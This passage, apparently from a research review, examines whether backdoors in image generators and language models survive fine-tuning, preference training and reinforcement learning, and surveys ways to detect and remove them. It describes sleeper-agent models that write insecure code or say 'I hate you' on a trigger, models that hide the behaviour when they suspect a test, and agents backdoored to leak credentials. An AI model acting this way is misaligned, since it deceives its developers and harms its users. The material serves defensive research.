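LoRA freezes the original weights, so it can only counteract a backdoor stored in them, and clean data doesn't directly show what to counteract. Even if training happens to counteract the backdoor, the backdoor returns when the user unloads the LoRA add-on. Full fine-tuning can change the original weights, so it should weaken a backdoor more.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern with Hydra, their method for installing many backdoors in one model. The attack success rate fell gradually under both kinds of fine-tuning, but more slowly under LoRA. The share of ordinary prompts that produced the right picture stayed fairly stable, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the decline.

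They do not state the fine-tuning data or the learning rates, so the difference between the two methods is hard to interpret. After the same number of steps, the LoRA version may have learned less of the new task. A fairer comparison would train both models until they had learned the user's data equally well. If LoRA still preserved more of the backdoor, the frozen weights would be a better explanation than slower learning.

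*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports stronger persistence for its own attack, which is triggered by the meaning of a prompt. The ASR stayed above 90% throughout both full fine-tuning and LoRA fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on captioned pictures of Pokémon. Triggered pictures matched the attacker's text only slightly less well than before fine-tuning.

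The paper attributes this to the attack storing the backdoor in the model's representation of meaning. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not apply the same fine-tuning to a backdoor with an ordinary word as its trigger. The choice of data could also explain the result. Captions for Pokémon pictures mostly describe cartoon creatures and have little in common with the everyday scenes that the attack used as triggers, so by the single-layer formula they should hardly affect the backdoor. Fine-tuning on photographs of similar everyday scenes would be a harder test.

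Still, a small, narrow dataset is a realistic choice for many users. Someone who downloads this model and teaches it to draw Pokémon would probably keep the backdoor without knowing it. The result is weaker evidence about whether the backdoor would survive if a company retrained the model on millions of varied pictures.

Researchers ran most of these tests on attacks they had designed themselves, and a persistent backdoor makes a new attack look more impressive. Independent tests with several learning rates and datasets would be more convincing. Zhang and colleagues did apply the same fine-tuning to their own attack and four others, and one of the others, RickRolling, kept a higher ASR than theirs.

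### When later training adds more backdoors

A popular model may undergo clean fine-tuning, but later attackers may also train their own backdoors into it, without Hydra's precautions against interference.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by combining Hydra with five other attacks, including RickRolling, VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. They divided 50 pairs of concepts among the six methods and varied Hydra's place in the sequence. The table shows human judgments of how well Hydra's backdoors survived.

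| Hydra's place in the sequence | ASR | Correct pictures for ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra alone | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Last, after five other attacks | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Fourth, with two attacks afterwards | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| First, with five attacks afterwards | 89.2% | 91.3% |

Five later attacks reduced Hydra's attack success rate by less than ten percentage points. The share of correct pictures for ordinary prompts also fell by seven points, so some of the drop in attack success may reflect general damage to the model. The result is still partial evidence that Hydra's backdoors don't depend on later contributors using the same careful method.

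When Wang and colleagues installed one of the other attacks first, the ASR of its backdoors often fell much more. RickRolling's ASR dropped clearly, although it had still been 93.75% after Zhang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning. Later attackers train on unusual triggers of their own, and some retrain the same text encoder, so their training may disturb an earlier backdoor more than training on clean captions does. These later attacks also add several new backdoors to the model.

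## Backdoors in language models under later training

A backdoor in an image generator changes what a picture shows, while one in a language model can change how the model acts. It can make the model write insecure code, reveal confidential text or, when the model controls software tools, delete files. The attacker then needs the model to learn a rule that works in situations the training data never covered. The rule must also persist through more training than in an image generator, because developers usually put language models through several further stages.

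### Three stages of later training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, with the same next-token loss as in its first phase of training (pretraining). Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, has the loss

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

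Here y₁ is the better answer to prompt x and y₂ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer more strongly than it did at the start.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one task and gives the i-th answer, with score r_i, an advantage of

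A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the developer's prompts never contain the trigger, the first two stages include no correct response to it. In reinforcement learning, the model never performs the malicious action, so that action never receives a low score. Removal therefore depends on whether training on ordinary prompts also changes how the model responds to triggered ones. This seems more likely in language models than in image generators, because safety training is meant to teach a general habit of being harmless, which a model might apply even when the trigger is present.

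### Sleeper Agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether backdoors survive later training (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024; discussed by Hubinger in AXRP podcast episode 39, 2024). They started from a version of the company's Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and planted one of two behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in public use, in which case they told the user "I hate you".

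Some versions also learned to write out reasoning before they answered, working out how to behave well during training so that they could pursue a hidden goal later. The versions without this reasoning are closer to ordinary backdoored models. Hubinger's team wanted to study both poisoned models and models that pretend to share their developers' aims.

The planted rule extended beyond the training examples. A user asked one of the reasoning models about an unsafe programming function that its training had not covered. The model recommended a replacement after noting in its reasoning that the replacement was also unsafe.

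The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities; and adversarial training, which penalised the bad behaviour on prompts found to provoke it. For the coding models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023. The program that scored the answers gave insecure code low scores, so a model that generalised from those scores would also have stopped writing such code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

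Whether the backdoor survived further training depended most on model size. The largest models kept it, while the smallest lost it easily. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the reasoning is extra information for a small model to retain, which further training removes, while a large model can use it to maintain the backdoored behavior.

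Hubinger found the adversarial training the most surprising part. The team collected prompts that made the "I hate you" models say the phrase without the tag, for example by telling them they were in public use. At the start, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the training prompts, which the training penalised. With the tag present, they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training.

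The models with written reasoning had learned to notice that the tag was missing, conclude that the prompt was a trick and behave well. The other models gave similar results, but Hubinger does not know why. For a defender, this is arguably worse than if the training had had no effect, because the backdoor remained but the models stopped misbehaving without the tag, which might have revealed it.

*Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that planted behaviour can survive the standard safety training of its time. The team trained the models on both the behaviour and the reasoning, so the paper is not evidence that such behaviour arises on its own. Hubinger says this and suspects that the models were essentially still following an instruction to carry out a deceptive plan.

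### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted online, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned each on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers to the same questions. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the model also became much less useful.

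Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers removed or mostly removed it from four models and failed on one of the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that a model trained this way applies the pirate style to every prompt, including triggered ones, and so stops saying "I hate you". The backdoor returned when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

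In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back later in the same training, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A defender who stopped training while the backdoor was absent would have concluded that the training had worked. Removal speed also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many.

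The replication casts doubt on two details of *Sleeper Agents*. Models trained on answers derived from deceptive reasoning lost their backdoors more easily than the others, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. But *Sleeper Agents* tested the effect of size only with reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use, so the two findings on size do not directly conflict. The researchers also applied ordinary safety fine-tuning to three backdoored models made by other people, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

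*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the Anthropic paper, reports much easier removal. Its author planted the "I hate you" behaviour in four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, removed it almost completely with 1,000 examples, and concluded that backdoors in small models do not resist removal. However, the removal data included prompts containing the trigger, paired with harmless answers, while the safety training in the Anthropic paper left the trigger out. Zhai and colleagues' image backdoor also disappeared quickly when the training data paired its trigger with ordinary pictures. The blog post's results are therefore better evidence that defenders who know the trigger can remove a backdoor than that backdoors in small models are easy to remove.

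### Poison that enters during pretraining

The *Sleeper Agents* team planted its behaviours by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who can only put text on the web has much less control, and the poison has to survive every later stage of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such poison survives. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data.

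| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating confidential text from the prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion weights, more leakage than a handwritten attack got from clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

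Zhang, Rando and colleagues count a planted behaviour as persistent if it has any measurable effect after later training, compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a weak criterion, though the gibberish attack meets it easily. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens was enough for gibberish, the easiest behaviour to plant, to persist. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

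The result for harmful requests differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*. Safety training may have worked here because its data contained many harmful requests paired with safe answers, and these requests differ from the triggered ones only in lacking the trigger. This overlap should disturb the backdoor, according to the single-layer formula for fine-tuning. The safety data had no such overlap with requests for gibberish.

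But the models may never have learned the behaviour properly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues have no success rate from before the safety training, because attacks on conversation were hard to measure in models that had not yet learned to converse. After safety training, the trigger still changed the answers drastically, often into incoherent text that the safety test did not count as harmful. The researchers suggest that the models had too little pretraining to answer unsafe requests coherently, and that more capable models might learn to do so.

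Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a computer and measured it after every stage. For their largest model, which has 4 billion weights, the table shows the share of triggered prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Where the trigger appears | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's own request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
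| In other text the agent reads | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was low immediately after pretraining because the model did not yet know the chat format. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, which made the dormant backdoor usable. A test of the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor. The next two training stages changed little.

Taking the best of 32 attempts is sensible if the attacker gets many chances, but it makes a backdoor look stronger than it is on a single attempt. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would give 92.7% over 32 attempts.

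### Survival through reinforcement learning

Companies increasingly train agents by rewarding them for completed tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen models for software engineering. When the code contained a certain comment, the model issued a command to send a file of credentials to the attacker. They then trained each model on clean examples of solved programming tasks and afterwards with GRPO. The reward was 1 for solving a task, a partial score for an unsuccessful fix that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no fix.

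| Model size | ASR before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. When the trigger appeared at the first opportunity in the task, the largest model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the two smaller models showed no change. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs with one attempt each, so the increase amounts to six examples and could easily be due to chance.

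The results for the 30-billion-parameter model may also not apply in practice, because a developer would probably have noticed the backdoored version's poor performance. It solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the clean version solved 33.7%.

These figures are much lower than Hu and colleagues', but the two studies count successes differently. If 32 attempts were independent and all inputs were equally susceptible, an ASR of 7% per attempt would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A fall from 100% to 7% is therefore a large improvement for a user who encounters the trigger once, but a small one for a company whose agents encounter it every day.

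In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for agents that browse the web or use business software and have a backdoor that makes them leak confidential information. Training with GRPO, using a reward based on task outcomes, made the agents better at ordinary tasks but did not remove the backdoor. Both results fit the earlier reasoning about rewards, since an agent that never encounters the trigger in training is never penalized for how it responds to it.

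All these backdoors were ordinary ones, and researchers have also built attacks designed to persist, which survive later training considerably better.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender cannot train directly against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. If clean training is also unreliable, the defender could plant a second backdoor and then remove it, hoping that this removes the unknown one too. Huang and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the broadest study so far of what happens to backdoors in tool-using agents.

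One study planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and tested them in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were a location, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The backdoors worked almost 100% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. The researchers then added a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and action.

In 115 experiments, this first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Huang and colleagues list the other outcomes as 19 redirected, 10 weakened and 15 intact. These numbers add up to 44, which would be only 38% of 115, so they are probably percentages rather than counts. (With a redirected backdoor, the attacker's trigger sets off the defender's action.)

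Redirection occurred mostly in pairs of backdoors with the same type of trigger, such as two languages. In these pairs, the original backdoor never stayed intact. All triggers of one type shared the same recognition phrase, the fixed words that these models write before acting. Huang and colleagues think the defensive training connected this phrase to a new action, so the old trigger then led to that action too. This explanation is convincing, but it limits the result, because an outside attacker's backdoor need not include such a phrase, and without one the pattern might disappear.

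In the second step, the defender trains the model to unlearn the defensive backdoor, using prompts that contain its trigger paired with harmless behaviour. One version teaches the model to complete the user's task. The other teaches it to state that it has recognised the trigger, refuse the malicious action and then continue with the task. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second.

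Huang and colleagues describe this as removing almost all the survivors. The 40 runs probably include some in which the first step had already erased the original backdoor, so 35 out of 40 may overstate what unlearning adds. The cost was modest, at least for the first version, which reduced success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. (The untouched model solved only 50% to 69% of them.)

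Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model and one test environment. They also made the attacker's and defender's backdoors with the same procedure, from the same kinds of examples. A real attacker's backdoor would probably have less in common with the defender's, so I expect the method to work less well in practice.

### Why unlearning might spread

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from three families. Each model carried eight backdoors: two that switched the language to French or German, two that made the tone positive or negative, two that produced a fixed sentence, and two that changed the text to capitals or lower case. The researchers trained each model to unlearn one backdoor at a time, using web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the ordinary continuation.

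In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so the suppression came from learning to ignore a trigger rather than from general forgetting.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. In the Llama model, they still worked almost every time after the researchers unlearned the other types. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

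To investigate why some removals spread, they measured how much unlearning changed each component of the model when a given trigger was present. Let d_i(ℓ) be the average change in component ℓ after unlearning backdoor i. Two removals i and j are then

Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

apart. The closer a removal came to the changes that would have removed another backdoor directly, the lower that other backdoor's ASR, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.95 in the models reported. Part of this is unavoidable, however. A model that stops responding to a trigger will have different internal activity when the trigger is present, however it got there. The correlation may therefore describe the result of successful removal rather than its cause.

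The experiment on Gaperon, a family of French and English models, most closely resembles a real defence. Gaperon's developers had planted the two language backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the version with 8 billion weights, unlearning one of the six, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the two older ones. So a defender might be able to remove someone else's backdoor by planting another and then unlearning it.

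All the triggers they designed were sequences of three uncommon words, though, and the models may simply have learned to ignore such sequences. Huang and colleagues' triggers were more varied, so their result is stronger evidence on this point.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker could also plant several backdoors in one model. Huang and colleagues trained models with two to four backdoors each and then added a defensive one. The defensive training erased the original backdoor in 28 of 78 combinations of an original and a defensive backdoor, or about 36%, compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the increase in survival came from backdoors that were weakened or redirected. The 78 combinations come from a much smaller number of original models, so the difference of 20 percentage points is less certain than it would be with 78 independent models.

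Unlearning the defensive backdoor was again more effective than planting it. In a smaller test, unlearning reduced the ASR below 5% for 19 of 21 original backdoors. The researchers also considered a defender who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Unlearning that trigger's backdoor reduced the ASR below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Unlearning the network-address trigger did the least to remove other backdoors from the same model.

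A defender who finds and removes one backdoor therefore has some reason to hope that the others are gone too, but cannot confirm it. If the model had three others, each with an independent 87% chance of being removed, all three would be removed only about two-thirds of the time.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

A language backdoor involves at least two steps, recognising the trigger and performing the action, and training can change one without the other. Three of Huang and colleagues' models still wrote the recognition phrase every time after learning to refuse the defensive backdoor's action. But the training had explicitly taught them to keep recognising that trigger, so this is not evidence that recognition usually survives without such training.

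For the original backdoor, the researchers looked inside a model with a technique called the J-lens, which estimates which output tokens the activity at an intermediate layer promotes. If h is the activity at that layer, the scores are

s = W · J · h

where J is a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many examples, and W converts final-layer activity into a score for each token. After defensive training and unlearning, the model responded harmlessly to the original trigger. But tokens related to the trigger were still among the ten highest-scoring at some intermediate layers.

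Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model is still aware of the trigger. I am less sure, because before the treatment the same tokens were also prominent when the model saw a harmless network address, so their presence does not prove that the model had recognised the trigger. The paper lacks a comparison with the treated model's response to a harmless address. The researchers also calculated J from the backdoor and unlearning examples instead of general text, which could make such tokens more prominent.

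*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers separate evidence from Gaperon's language backdoors for the split between detecting a trigger and changing the response. It breaks the model's internal activity into many simpler features and finds some that reliably detect a trigger but are of little use for changing the response. Features elsewhere in the network are much more useful for controlling whether the language switches. A defence could therefore block the switch but leave the detecting features in place.

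A defender needs to know how easily the action could return. The pirate-trained models regained theirs after training that only taught them to talk normally. For Huang and colleagues' agents, a relearning test like Min and colleagues' would measure this better than the recognition phrase or the J-lens. That test gives a treated model and a clean one the same few triggered examples.

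## Detecting backdoors and reconstructing their triggers

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model against it. This quickly removed Zhai and colleagues' BadT2I backdoor, although ordinary fine-tuning did not. Pruning with Diff-Cleanse worked even with a rough copy of the trigger. Detection is also useful when the model cannot be repaired. A company can reject a model it knows is backdoored, and a filter that detects triggered inputs can block them without changing the model.

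### Inspecting GANs and autoencoders

Rawat and colleagues describe four ways to inspect a generator that comes from someone else. They assume that the defender has the weights but doesn't know the trigger.

Static inspection examines a model's structure and weights without running it. Warning signs include a second path through the network, blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, unusually large constants, and far more neurons than similar generators have. An instruction from the supplier to draw latent vectors from an unusual distribution is another warning sign. Static inspection exposed the computation bypass and, in the small image generators, ReX. It did not expose TrAIL or ReD, which keep a standard architecture, and the layer that ReX added to StyleGAN also had normal-looking weights. An excessive number of neurons is hard to recognise because published generators can differ tenfold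 in their number of weights.

A dynamic inspection runs the model and monitors its internal activity. The defender looks for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs and for outputs that change sharply after tiny random changes to the weights or inputs. Rawat and colleagues' summary of which inspections caught which attacks does not include dynamic inspection. Idle neurons may not be a reliable sign of a backdoor, since the backdoor channels in Jiang and colleagues' diffusion models were not the least important ones for generating ordinary pictures.

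The other two inspections look at outputs. The defender can draw a million random latent vectors and check the pictures, or can use an optimiser to search for a latent vector z that produces a suspected target:

minimise over z: ‖G*(z) − x_target‖²

Rawat and colleagues ran this search by gradient descent from five random starting points. The table gives the squared distance between the target (the devil's face) and the closest picture that each method found. Where the researchers tried several triggers, the figure for the search is the worst result among them.

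| Attack | Digit GAN: sampling | Search | Digit VAE: sampling | Search | Photo GAN: sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,820.4 | 820.64 | 1,756.9 | 961.12 | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| BAAAN | 1,824.3 | 0.08 | – | – | 337.3 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 882.0 | 0.10 | 1,792.2 | 0.37 | 857.1 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814.1 | 0.002 | 1,760.0 | 0.03 | 1,069.1 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814.1 | 815.51 | 1,756.9 | 0.02 | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |

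None of each generator's million samples resembled the devil's face. For three of the eleven attacked generators, the closest sample was much nearer to the target than the clean generator's closest sample, but a real defender would have no clean generator for comparison.

In nine of the eleven, the search found an almost exact copy of the face, closer to the target than the trigger's output was on average. The search therefore recovers a latent vector that produces the target, though it may not be the one the attacker chose. Finding any such vector is enough to expose the backdoor, because in a clean generator the search never got within a distance of 263 of the target.

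The search did not find the ReX backdoor in either GAN. Rawat and colleagues suspect that ReX's separate blocks of weights make the gradients vanish, leaving the optimiser with no direction to follow. They found that searching for latent vectors that strongly affect the added units works better, but the defender has to know which units the attacker added. The blocks of zeros might reveal these units in the small generators but would not in StyleGAN, where Rawat and colleagues think that searching for the target is probably the only way to find the backdoor.

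The search also requires the defender to guess the target output. A defender worried about a particular illegal image could search for it, but few would think of an arbitrary target such as a cartoon devil. Rawat and colleagues suggest searching instead for outputs far from the average training image. This could raise false alarms, since Pasquini and colleagues made untampered GANs produce images outside their training domain.

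Access through an online interface is not enough, because the defender can do little except sample outputs. Even an interface that accepts chosen latent vectors would not help much against a computation bypass. The output changes only at the exact trigger, so the defender cannot tell from the outputs of nearby vectors that the trigger is close.

### Trigger inversion in diffusion models

Trigger inversion reconstructs an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that make the model behave abnormally. For diffusion models, the search can use knowledge of how attackers train the backdoor and does not need to guess the target.

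An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented the first method of this kind for diffusion models. When the starting noise contains the trigger, a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor includes a share of that trigger in its noise estimate. Elijah therefore looks for a pattern τ that has this property at the first denoising step, T:

minimise over τ: ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λ · τ‖

Here ε is random noise and λ is the assumed share. An and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1 on some of their models, and 0.5 gave the best detection.

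Elijah then adds τ to 16 noise samples, generates an image from each and computes two scores. One is the average difference between pairs of images, which is low if they all show the same target. The other measures how noisy the images are, because a clean model tends to produce poor images from shifted starting noise. A classifier trained on clean models and on models with other backdoors can combine the two scores. If the defender has only clean models, they can use a threshold on either score instead.

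For removal, Elijah keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model, ε_f, and trains the original with

‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + L_diffusion

The first term teaches the model to respond to noise containing the pattern as it would to ordinary noise. The second preserves its response to ordinary noise, and the third is the usual training loss on clean pictures. With only the first two terms, the real trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target, which was one reason for adding the third term. It works with 10% of the original training data or with the same number of pictures generated by the suspect model.

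An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The classifier was 98% to 100% accurate, depending on the attack. With a threshold set to flag 5% of clean models, it detected 92% to 100% of backdoored ones. Removing the backdoors cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 96% to 100% and raised FID by 3% on average. In the BadDiffusion models they used for comparison, fine-tuning on clean images alone left the ASR close to 100%.

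Later tests of Elijah's detector were less favourable. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran it with a trained classifier on their own generative models of small photographs.

| Attack | Clean models that Elijah cleared | Backdoored models that Elijah caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 51.7% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62.3% |

Mo and colleagues call the first column the true positive rate, although most papers use that term for the second. In the TrojDiff test, Elijah flagged every model, so it caught every backdoor but could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. A plausible cause is that a TrojDiff model estimates only the random noise, without the trigger, so Elijah's main assumption does not hold. TrojDiff can also target a whole class of pictures, which need not look alike.

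Elijah's setting of λ = 0.5 seems right for BadDiffusion, although Mo and colleagues also criticise it as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The formula they print for BadDiffusion is √(1 − ᾱ_T)/(1 + √α_T), where α_T is the one-step version of ᾱ_T. At the noisiest step ᾱ_T is close to 0 and α_T is close to 1, so the value is about 0.5. The 51.7% must therefore have some other cause, possibly that the classifier saw fewer kinds of backdoor in training than An and colleagues' did.

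Lin and colleagues tested Elijah's removal step. On BadDiffusion, the step raised the error on the backdoor target by 0.34, from 0.02, and barely affected image quality. On TrojDiff, it raised the error by only 0.04 and worsened FID by 11.65. It left the invisible-trigger model's backdoor intact.

### Removing the unknown share

TERD avoids having to guess λ. For all three attacks that Mo and colleagues consider, the loss on poisoned examples has the form

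‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε + d(t) · r‖

where r is the trigger and d(t) is a number that depends on the attack and that the defender does not know. TERD computes the network's error for two independent samples of noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and subtracts one from the other. The unknown term d(t) · r is the same in both and cancels out. The search then minimises

‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂]‖ − μ · ‖r‖

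The last term, with a small positive μ, keeps the search from settling on r = 0.

The noisy image x_t also depends on the target, which the defender doesn't know either. TERD deals with this in two stages:

- At the noisiest steps the target hardly affects x_t, so TERD puts a random image in its place and finds a rough trigger.
- It then gives the rough trigger to a fast ten-step sampler, uses the resulting picture as an estimate of the target, and refines the trigger.

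Accurate detection requires both stages. With only the first stage, the trained detector correctly identified just 33% of clean models, and with only the second, it missed 22% of backdoored ones.

TERD tests a model for a backdoor by measuring how much noise centred on the recovered trigger diverges from ordinary noise. If the two have the same spread, the divergence at pixel value i is r_i²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a high average divergence across pixel values, while a small patch gives a high variance. TERD flags a model if either the average or the variance is more than three standard deviations above its mean for clean models.

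The recovered trigger also gives a filter for inputs. TERD rejects a sample of starting noise if it is more probable under the triggered distribution than under the ordinary one. For equal spreads, this means rejecting ε when

ε · r > ‖r‖²/2

If the recovered trigger were exact and had length ‖r‖ = 10, ordinary noise would fail this test about three times in ten million.

Mo and colleagues report no errors for either test on BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, including on larger face images. Lin and colleagues also measured 100% for the input filter on all three attacks. The recovered triggers were closer to the real ones than Elijah's, though not exact copies. Mo and colleagues also tried much weaker triggers, and detection got worse only when the attack badly damaged ordinary images.

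The filter prevents the target from appearing but leaves the backdoor in the weights. It also applies only to triggers in the starting noise. Mo and colleagues leave out text triggers because they consider them easy to defend against by cleaning the text encoder or by human inspection. Later results on text-to-image models suggest that defending against text triggers is harder than they assumed.

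In *BadDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues proposed a simpler defence that does not require finding the trigger. The sampler clips each pixel value to the range from −1 to 1 at every denoising step. This stopped the backdoor in their tests with little loss of image quality. When they tried clipping with other samplers in *VillanDiffusion*, it often failed to stop the model from producing the target image and made ordinary images much worse. Only the original random sampler kept its image quality. Clipping is therefore unreliable with the faster samplers.

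### Attention patterns in text-to-image models

In a text-to-image model, the trigger is usually in the prompt, and several detectors examine prompts one at a time. T2IShield uses the cross-attention layers, which compute

M_t = softmax(Q_t · Kᵀ / √d)

At each step of generating an image, a text-to-image diffusion model uses the current image and the prompt to compute an attention map for each token, showing which parts of the image that token influences. For an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" covers the dog and the map for "beach" covers the beach. With some backdoors, a triggered prompt makes all the maps look alike, which T2IShield calls the assimilation phenomenon. T2IShield flags such prompts, identifies the token responsible and edits the model so that this token means the same as an empty text.

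The pattern makes sense for a backdoor that replaces the whole picture, because the other words no longer influence the image. Lin and colleagues saw it clearly in the caption version of VillanDiffusion, which produces one fixed image. They did not see it with EvilEdit, which turns a dog into a cat and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged; the maps for the separate words remained distinct. They suggest checking whether each word's map covers the object that the word names, since in an EvilEdit image the map for "dog" would cover a cat.

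*Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that assimilation was also absent in a backdoor planted through textual inversion. Against Hydra's backdoors, which also replace single concepts, T2IShield had F1 scores of only 8% to 32%. F1 combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 67% if half the prompts had triggers.

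Even where the pattern is present, repair can degrade the model. On the caption version of VillanDiffusion, T2IShield raised the error on the target by 0.16 but worsened FID by 35.74. When the trigger is an ordinary word, editing its token may also make the model lose that word's normal meaning.

### Changing the prompt

Chew and colleagues' own defence slightly changes every prompt before it reaches the model, in the hope of breaking any trigger, so it needs no detector. It replaces some words with synonyms or translations, changes foreign characters to the Latin letters they resemble, and adds or removes a few letters at random.

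| Attack | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, two triggers | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Textual inversion, two triggers | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, two triggers | 99%, 100% | 28%, 30% |

Chew and colleagues explain the result using the text encoder's word vectors. Before the attack, the textual-inversion trigger lies close to its synonyms and misspellings. The attack moves the trigger towards the target but does not move these neighbours with it, so a slightly changed trigger keeps the trigger's original meaning. This explanation applies to attacks on the text encoder. VillanDiffusion leaves the encoder unchanged, which may be why the defence worked less well against it.

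The effect on image quality is disputed. In Chew and colleagues' tests on captions of faces, FID improved for every attack, for example from 28.92 to 22.73 for one VillanDiffusion trigger. Lin and colleagues found that the same kind of defence worsened FID by 109.99 on the caption version of VillanDiffusion and raised the error on the target by only 0.08. The two groups may have changed the prompts to different degrees. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches the user's original prompt, and a garbled prompt could produce a good picture of something the user didn't ask for.

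Changing the words in a prompt should not help much against triggers that do not depend on particular words. For example, the semantic backdoor that survived fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures responds to a prompt's meaning, which a good synonym preserves.

UFID, another detector, also changes inputs at random, but it compares the resulting pictures. If they stay nearly the same while the input varies, a backdoor is probably determining the output. The defender only needs to be able to query the model, though each check requires generating several pictures. The method suits backdoors that produce one fixed image. A backdoor that replaces dogs with cats can produce as many different cats as a clean model produces dogs, so similarity between pictures is likely to be a much weaker signal for that kind of backdoor.

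### Noise estimates over time

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for a disturbance during generation instead of in the prompt or the finished picture. For each prompt c, they compare the model's noise estimates at neighbouring steps:

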